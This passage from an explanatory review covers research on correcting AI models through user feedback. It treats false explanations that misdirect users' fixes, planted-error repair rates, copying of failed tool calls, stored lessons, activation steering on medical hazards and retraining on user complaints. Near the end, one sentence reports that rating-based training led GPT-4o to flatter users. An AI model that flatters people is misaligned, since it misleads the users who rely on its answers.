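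The database runs exactly the query it receives, so an accurate description of the query explains how the database got 80. The description doesn't explain why the model counted orders, but the user can correct this query without knowing that. Malaviya and colleagues cite two papers by Elgohary and colleagues, from 2020 and 2021, on correcting such queries through feedback in ordinary language.

Malaviya's rationales come fairly close to this, because the model answers from the revised text. But another run of the model revises the rationale from the user's feedback, and it made the requested change in only about half to 70% of cases. The revised rationales also sometimes included quotations that were not in the passage. An answer could therefore become right while its explanation became less accurate, and a user who looked only at the answer would not notice.

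Editing a chain of thought is even less dependable, because the model may not need that text, as was the case in most of Cox and colleagues' tests. Editing is more promising for long calculations, where the model has to use its intermediate results.

The adjustable concepts in Guide Labs' Steerling model are closer to EluciDebug's bars. But a concept's label can be incomplete, so someone who turns down "sports" might also change how the model writes about gender.

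### Precise corrections of the wrong thing

All these methods can make feedback more specific, which is dangerous when the explanation is false. Suppose an assistant explained Gemma's randomNum error by writing that it had not understood the parameters. A conscientious user would add a clear, detailed comment defining them, but this did little in Karvonen and colleagues' tests. The true explanation, that the parameters' names had misled the model, would have pointed the user to the fix that worked, renaming them.

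Sharma and colleagues judged feedback by whether it referred to the goal, proposed an action and was clearly worded. The comment about the parameters would meet all three criteria. A study that measures only how well feedback is worded would therefore count the false explanation as a success.

A brief search found no study that measures how often false explanations lead people to make such misdirected corrections. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) assumes that a well-written but wrong account misleads the operator, and acknowledges that it does not test this. It cites research in which people accepted incorrect automated recommendations without looking for contrary evidence. That makes the danger likely, but writing a correction might prompt people to think harder than accepting a recommendation does.

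Das and colleagues came close to measuring how well people do when an explanation is wrong, but they report only how people did overall. Across ten versions of their model, the generated explanations were right about 82% of the time on average. Some of the errors confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to others, and a person who believed the wrong explanation would choose the wrong remedy.

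*CE-MRS* (2024), a study of planning for teams of robots, compares the number of changes people made with the number of errors they corrected, which reveals unnecessary changes. One kind of explanation led to fewer unnecessary changes than another, and nobody who received the less effective kind removed every error. The study did not compare true explanations with false ones, but the same measure would work for that.

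True explanations can also mislead people. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites research in which users drew conclusions about the whole system from an explanation of one output. An employee who learns that a forum post caused the refund error might ban all forum posts, including the only ones that explain how to repair an older product.

Researchers could study misdirected corrections with a fairly simple experiment. They would take errors with known causes, randomly give people a true explanation, a false one or none, and apply each person's correction in repeated runs. *ReplayRCA* (2026) already scores diagnoses written by AI models according to whether they repair a failed agent run. Two models that could not process images did well even on failures involving images, apparently because the right advice was often just to open the attachment. People might likewise find a good remedy without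 understanding the cause, or choose a bad one despite understanding it, so researchers should record the cause each person states as well as the correction.

Until there is better evidence, developers can limit how much a false explanation distorts feedback by asking users for the correct output before explaining the error. An employee who knows the policy can say that refunds end after 30 days without knowing why the assistant wrote 90. This correction remains useful even if the explanation later turns out to be false.

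## Whether the correction changes the output

Suppose an employee tells the shop's assistant that refunds end after 30 days. The correction may fix the current reply or the same mistake when other customers ask. It may also cause a new error, such as applying the 30-day limit to a product with a longer return period. Most studies measure only one or two of these effects. The effects depend on whether the correction stays in the conversation, becomes a stored instruction, guides a change to the model's activations or becomes training data.

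### Telling the model what is wrong

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* tested how much information a correction has to contain. The researchers took answers from OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult questions, such as programming tasks and logic puzzles, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in them. In one answer, Gemini removed the condition from a database command that should have deleted only inactive users, so the command would have deleted every user. Gemini also wrote three short user complaints about each error, one that supplied the fix, one that named the problem, and one that said only that the answer was wrong. Two models then revised the faulty answers.

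| What the model received | Errors repaired by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors repaired by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A complaint that it was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| A description of the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| The fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The smaller Qwen model repaired about 6 percentage points more errors when told what the problem was than when told only that its answer was wrong, and about 21 points more when given the fix. An explanation that only shows users where an answer went wrong may therefore help them less than the right answer would. Telling a model only that it is wrong may even do harm. When the planted error reversed a cause and its effect, Gemini repaired 79.6% of the answers after being told they were wrong and 84.8% without any feedback, though with roughly a hundred questions the difference could be due to chance.

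Gemini wrote the errors, the complaints and half of the repairs, so real mistakes could be harder to fix. The researchers also used complaints from real conversations, where the repair rate rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. However, an AI judge decided what counted as a repair, and on these conversations it agreed only weakly with a human checker (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

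The study measured whether one answer improved. The judge also looked for new errors, but the human checkers couldn't rule them out because the answers were long and technical.

Companies could easily miss the benefit of such corrections. The researchers selected cases where Gemini fixed the error only when given feedback, then used an AI judge to pick the better revision overall. The judge picked the corrected revision 55% of the time for planted errors and 34% for real complaints, apparently because it gave too much weight to style.

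### When a failed call stays in the transcript

An agent gets much of its feedback from software. If a tool call fails, the harness usually adds the call and the error message to the transcript and runs the model again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this record makes small models less likely to repeat the call. It made all six models tested more likely to repeat it. The models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial assistants have.

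Gumaan measured the effect as the corrective gain:

G = log(probability of the failed call before the record) − log(probability of the same call after it)

If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the gain G is −6.9 + 4.6 = −2.3. A positive gain would mean that the record made the call less likely. On simulated office tasks, such as looking up a contact, the average gain was −17.4 for a whole call. This is about −1 per token, so each token of the failed call became roughly 2.8 times as likely on average. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

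The main cause was copying, since language models tend to repeat text already in their input. To separate copying from the effect of the error message, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral acknowledgement that the software had recorded the call. The failed call was still almost as likely as before, and its presence alone accounted for 83% of the total effect. A longer error message that named the right argument made no measurable difference. In a second test, on repairing programs, Python's error messages made the model slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code, but copying far outweighed this effect.

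Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones, so the models were unlikely to write them at first. A model's own mistakes start out more probable. To study these, Gumaan let one model with half a billion parameters work freely on 24 tasks.

| What the harness did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and error message | 42% | 31% |
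| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 33% | 80% |
| Kept the call but blocked the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the attempt worked worst because it restored the input that had produced the mistake. The software always picked the most probable token, so the model made the same call again. Blocking the call reduced repetition but didn't help the model find a better one. The instruction not to repeat calls helped it solve more tasks, although the drop in repetition was small enough to be due to chance. According to one passage in the paper, the short description raised the success rate, but the results table shows a fall from 42% to 33%.

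These results suggest that a user who starts a new chat after a failure should also change the request. They don't show that larger chat models have the same problem. Qwen3-8B repaired 81% of the planted errors when it received the fix, even though the faulty answer was still in its input. In Gumaan's tests, the larger model in each family also copied less. A line through the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan warns against relying on that estimate because leaving out one model can move it to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion.

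### Saving the lesson for later questions

A stored instruction can carry a correction into new conversations. Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe in *FLEx* how to write one from a handful of explained errors. Their software collects a model's wrong answers to practice questions and groups those with similar activations. A person then examines the error closest to the centre of each group and writes an explanation meant to lead the model to the right answer.

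The software checks each explanation by adding it to the question and the wrong answer, then running the model again. If the model still gets the question wrong, the person rewrites the explanation or eventually tries another error from the group. Between 4 and 11 explanations were enough for each model and task.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then writes 50 possible summaries of the explanations. The software chooses the summary whose effect on the model's activations is closest to that of the full explanations, giving more weight to larger groups of errors. It adds this summary, which averages 162 tokens, to the prompt for every new question.

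Avsian and colleagues tested 11 models on hypothetical reasoning, school math and following instructions about how to reason. They measured the share of errors removed:

error reduction = (errors before − errors after) / errors before

The best result came from Qwen-32B on the instruction task, where accuracy rose from 78.3% to 96.3%, cutting the error rate by 83%. The average reduction across the models was 25% for hypothetical reasoning, 16% for math and 34% for instructions. On math, taking a majority vote over several attempts raised average accuracy more than FLEx did.

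Because the test questions were new, these figures show improvement on similar cases. But they are net figures, so they don't show whether there were also new errors. A gain of 18 points could come from 18 corrected answers per hundred questions, or from 20 corrected answers and 2 new errors.

The researchers also compared summaries based on different material. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

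| Basis of the summary | Hypothetical reasoning | Math | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanations that passed the check | +8.7 | +1.6 | +12.0 |
| Unchecked explanations by GPT-4o mini | −2.5 | −8.3 | −0.5 |
| Correct solutions without explanations | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.3 |

This is good evidence that explaining an error can improve later answers more than supplying the solution does. But in the tests with planted errors, supplying the fix worked best for correcting the current answer. The table doesn't separate the effect of checking the explanations from the effect of human authorship, because the checked explanations were also written by people. A product that stored a model's own unchecked explanations as lessons could well make its answers worse.

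An explanation can pass this check without being faithful. The questions on hypothetical reasoning have yes-or-no answers, so learning that "yes" was wrong might be enough for a model to answer "no". Summaries based on other models' errors also improved Qwen-7B's accuracy on these questions in nine of ten cases, by up to 6.7 points, compared with 8.1 for a summary of its own errors. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from good general advice about the task, which can help without accurately explaining why this particular model failed.

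FLEx applies its summary to every question, but many corrections should apply only sometimes. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) uses corrections with a built-in condition, such as "if a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative". The system decides separately whether a correction applies and how to use it. With one to seven of these corrections, accuracy rose by about 1 to 4 points on different parts of a set of reviews. A saved instruction about 9.11 and 9.8 could likewise include the condition "if the numbers are decimals", which would make it less likely to cause an error about software versions.

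### Steering the model away from an error

Removing the Bible-verse neurons with Monitor raised accuracy on number comparisons by 21 points, so changing activations can sometimes fix a whole class of errors. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had much less success with a medical task. They gave two small models 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 hazards (45%), and Steerling-8B, the model built around named concepts, detected 51 (35%).

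A probe trained on Qwen's activations did far better, with an AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one) of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen's activations contained nearly all the information needed, but its answers often didn't reflect it. They then tried several ways of steering the models towards the right answer.

| Model and change to its activations | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections lost |
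|---|---|---|
| Steerling: turned off 20 hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: turned off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: set 20 hazard-related features to the level typical of detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: pushed activations at layer 22 towards those of detected hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: made a stronger push of the same kind at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

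The Steerling results look more like random disturbance than repair. Turning off random concepts worked about as well as turning off hazard-related ones, which should make a model miss more hazards. Nearly all of Steerling's concept values were already close to zero, so turning them off should have done little. The baseline answers used random sampling, so some of the changes may be the usual variation between runs.

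The third row doesn't show that features are useless for correction. Basu and colleagues had to train their own sparse autoencoder, using only the 400 cases. On an average token, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active, a far larger share than in Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it probably separated concepts poorly. The researchers think later layers compensated for the change, but the change may also have been too weak to matter.

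The last method fixed 24% of the missed hazards and lost 6% of the correct detections. The researchers did not test a random direction at the same strength, but at half the strength their chosen direction clearly did better than a random one. They also tested the direction on the cases they had used to calculate it, so it might work less well on new patients.

Comparing 98.2% with 45% exaggerates the gap between what the model encoded and what it wrote. The 98.2% is an AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks hazardous cases above harmless ones, while the 45% is the share of hazards the model reported. The source of the cases may also have helped the probe. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only whether the doctor had written a case would have an AUROC of about 83%.

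The scoring software searched for keywords and missed some third-person warnings, such as advice to contact the patient's doctor, so it wrongly counted some hazards as missed. With a better scoring program, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, which suggests that the model had recognized about 40 of the 79 hazards originally counted as missed. Basu and colleagues argue that this flaw affected steered and unsteered replies equally. But steering could have reworded an adequate warning so that it matched the keywords, and they would have counted that as a fix.

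The study counted repairs and lost detections, but its main comparison leaves out false alarms. A model that recommended urgent care to everyone would fix every miss without losing any detections. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well steering could work with larger models and better tools, though they better support the claim that a good probe doesn't automatically provide a way to correct the model. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe to flag cases for human review instead, which wouldn't explain an error but could stop it from reaching a patient.

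### Retraining on what users report

*Clarify* retrained models using users' descriptions of the models' errors, though these models classified images rather than text. One sorted photos into land birds and water birds but relied partly on the background, so it often misclassified a land bird photographed over water. Users saw the correctly classified photos beside the misclassified ones and completed a sentence about what the misclassified ones contained. The software then showed how well their phrase separated the errors from the correct answers, so they could try a better one.

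To retrain the model, the software divides the images of the affected class into those that match the phrase and those that don't. It then minimizes

max(average loss on matching images, average loss on the other images)

Loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. If it were 0.9 for land birds over water and 0.1 for other land birds, training would concentrate on the first group until the two losses were closer.

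The 26 participants were not experts and spent less than three minutes per dataset on average. The table compares ordinary training with retraining on the participants' phrases, both for the bird photos and for a second task, recognizing blond hair.

| Task and training | Accuracy on the worst group | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary training | 63.4% | 96.0% |
| Birds, after users' descriptions | 69.8% | 84.1% |
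| Blond hair, ordinary training | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Blond hair, after users' descriptions | 83.7% | 93.2% |

The bird model improved by about 6 points on its worst group but lost about 12 points overall, so retraining caused many more errors than it fixed. The hair model did much better, though giving blond and non-blond images equal weight had already raised its worst-group accuracy to 65.8% without any descriptions. The researchers also selected each person's best phrase for these figures after seeing the retrained models' results. The paper's headline gain of 17.1% in worst-group accuracy is therefore incomplete without the overall accuracy. In an earlier abstract of the same work, *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*, the reported gain was 7.3%.

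The researchers also used the interface themselves on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. They found 31 kinds of image that the model often got wrong, such as sliding doors on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on these from 21.1% to 28.7%, so the model still got most of them wrong. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.2%.

For language models, developers can learn from ordinary replies. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer about whether water is wet. The model adds an unnecessary sentence, and the user objects. The training software puts the objection into the original prompt and recalculates the probability of each token in the old answer. The training signal for a token is

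A = log(probability with the objection / probability without it)

If the probability of an unnecessary word falls from 0.8 to 0.1, A is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, and training makes the word less likely. Tokens that become more probable get a positive signal. The model can already respond to a correction within a conversation, and the method uses that ability to change how it answers before anyone complains.

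The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but its score on a set of hard math and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

These benchmarks measure general ability and can reveal some new errors, but they don't show whether the models stopped making the mistakes users complained about. A direct test would be to train on some conversations that contain a particular complaint, then check whether the model repeats the error on similar conversations held back from training.

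Some corrections should not affect other people's answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, an AI filter classified only 47.9% of the feedback from real conversations as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it to be vegan is adding a preference rather than pointing out an error. Training on users' ratings can also reward the wrong behaviour, as OpenAI found when ratings contributed to flattery in GPT-4o.

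*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) proposes training an assistant to predict how a user would respond to a draft, including any correction, so it can revise the draft before showing it. Real users never see the discarded drafts, so simulated users supply the replies to them. The assistant may therefore learn to avoid the errors that simulated users notice, but real users often miss errors or object to something else.
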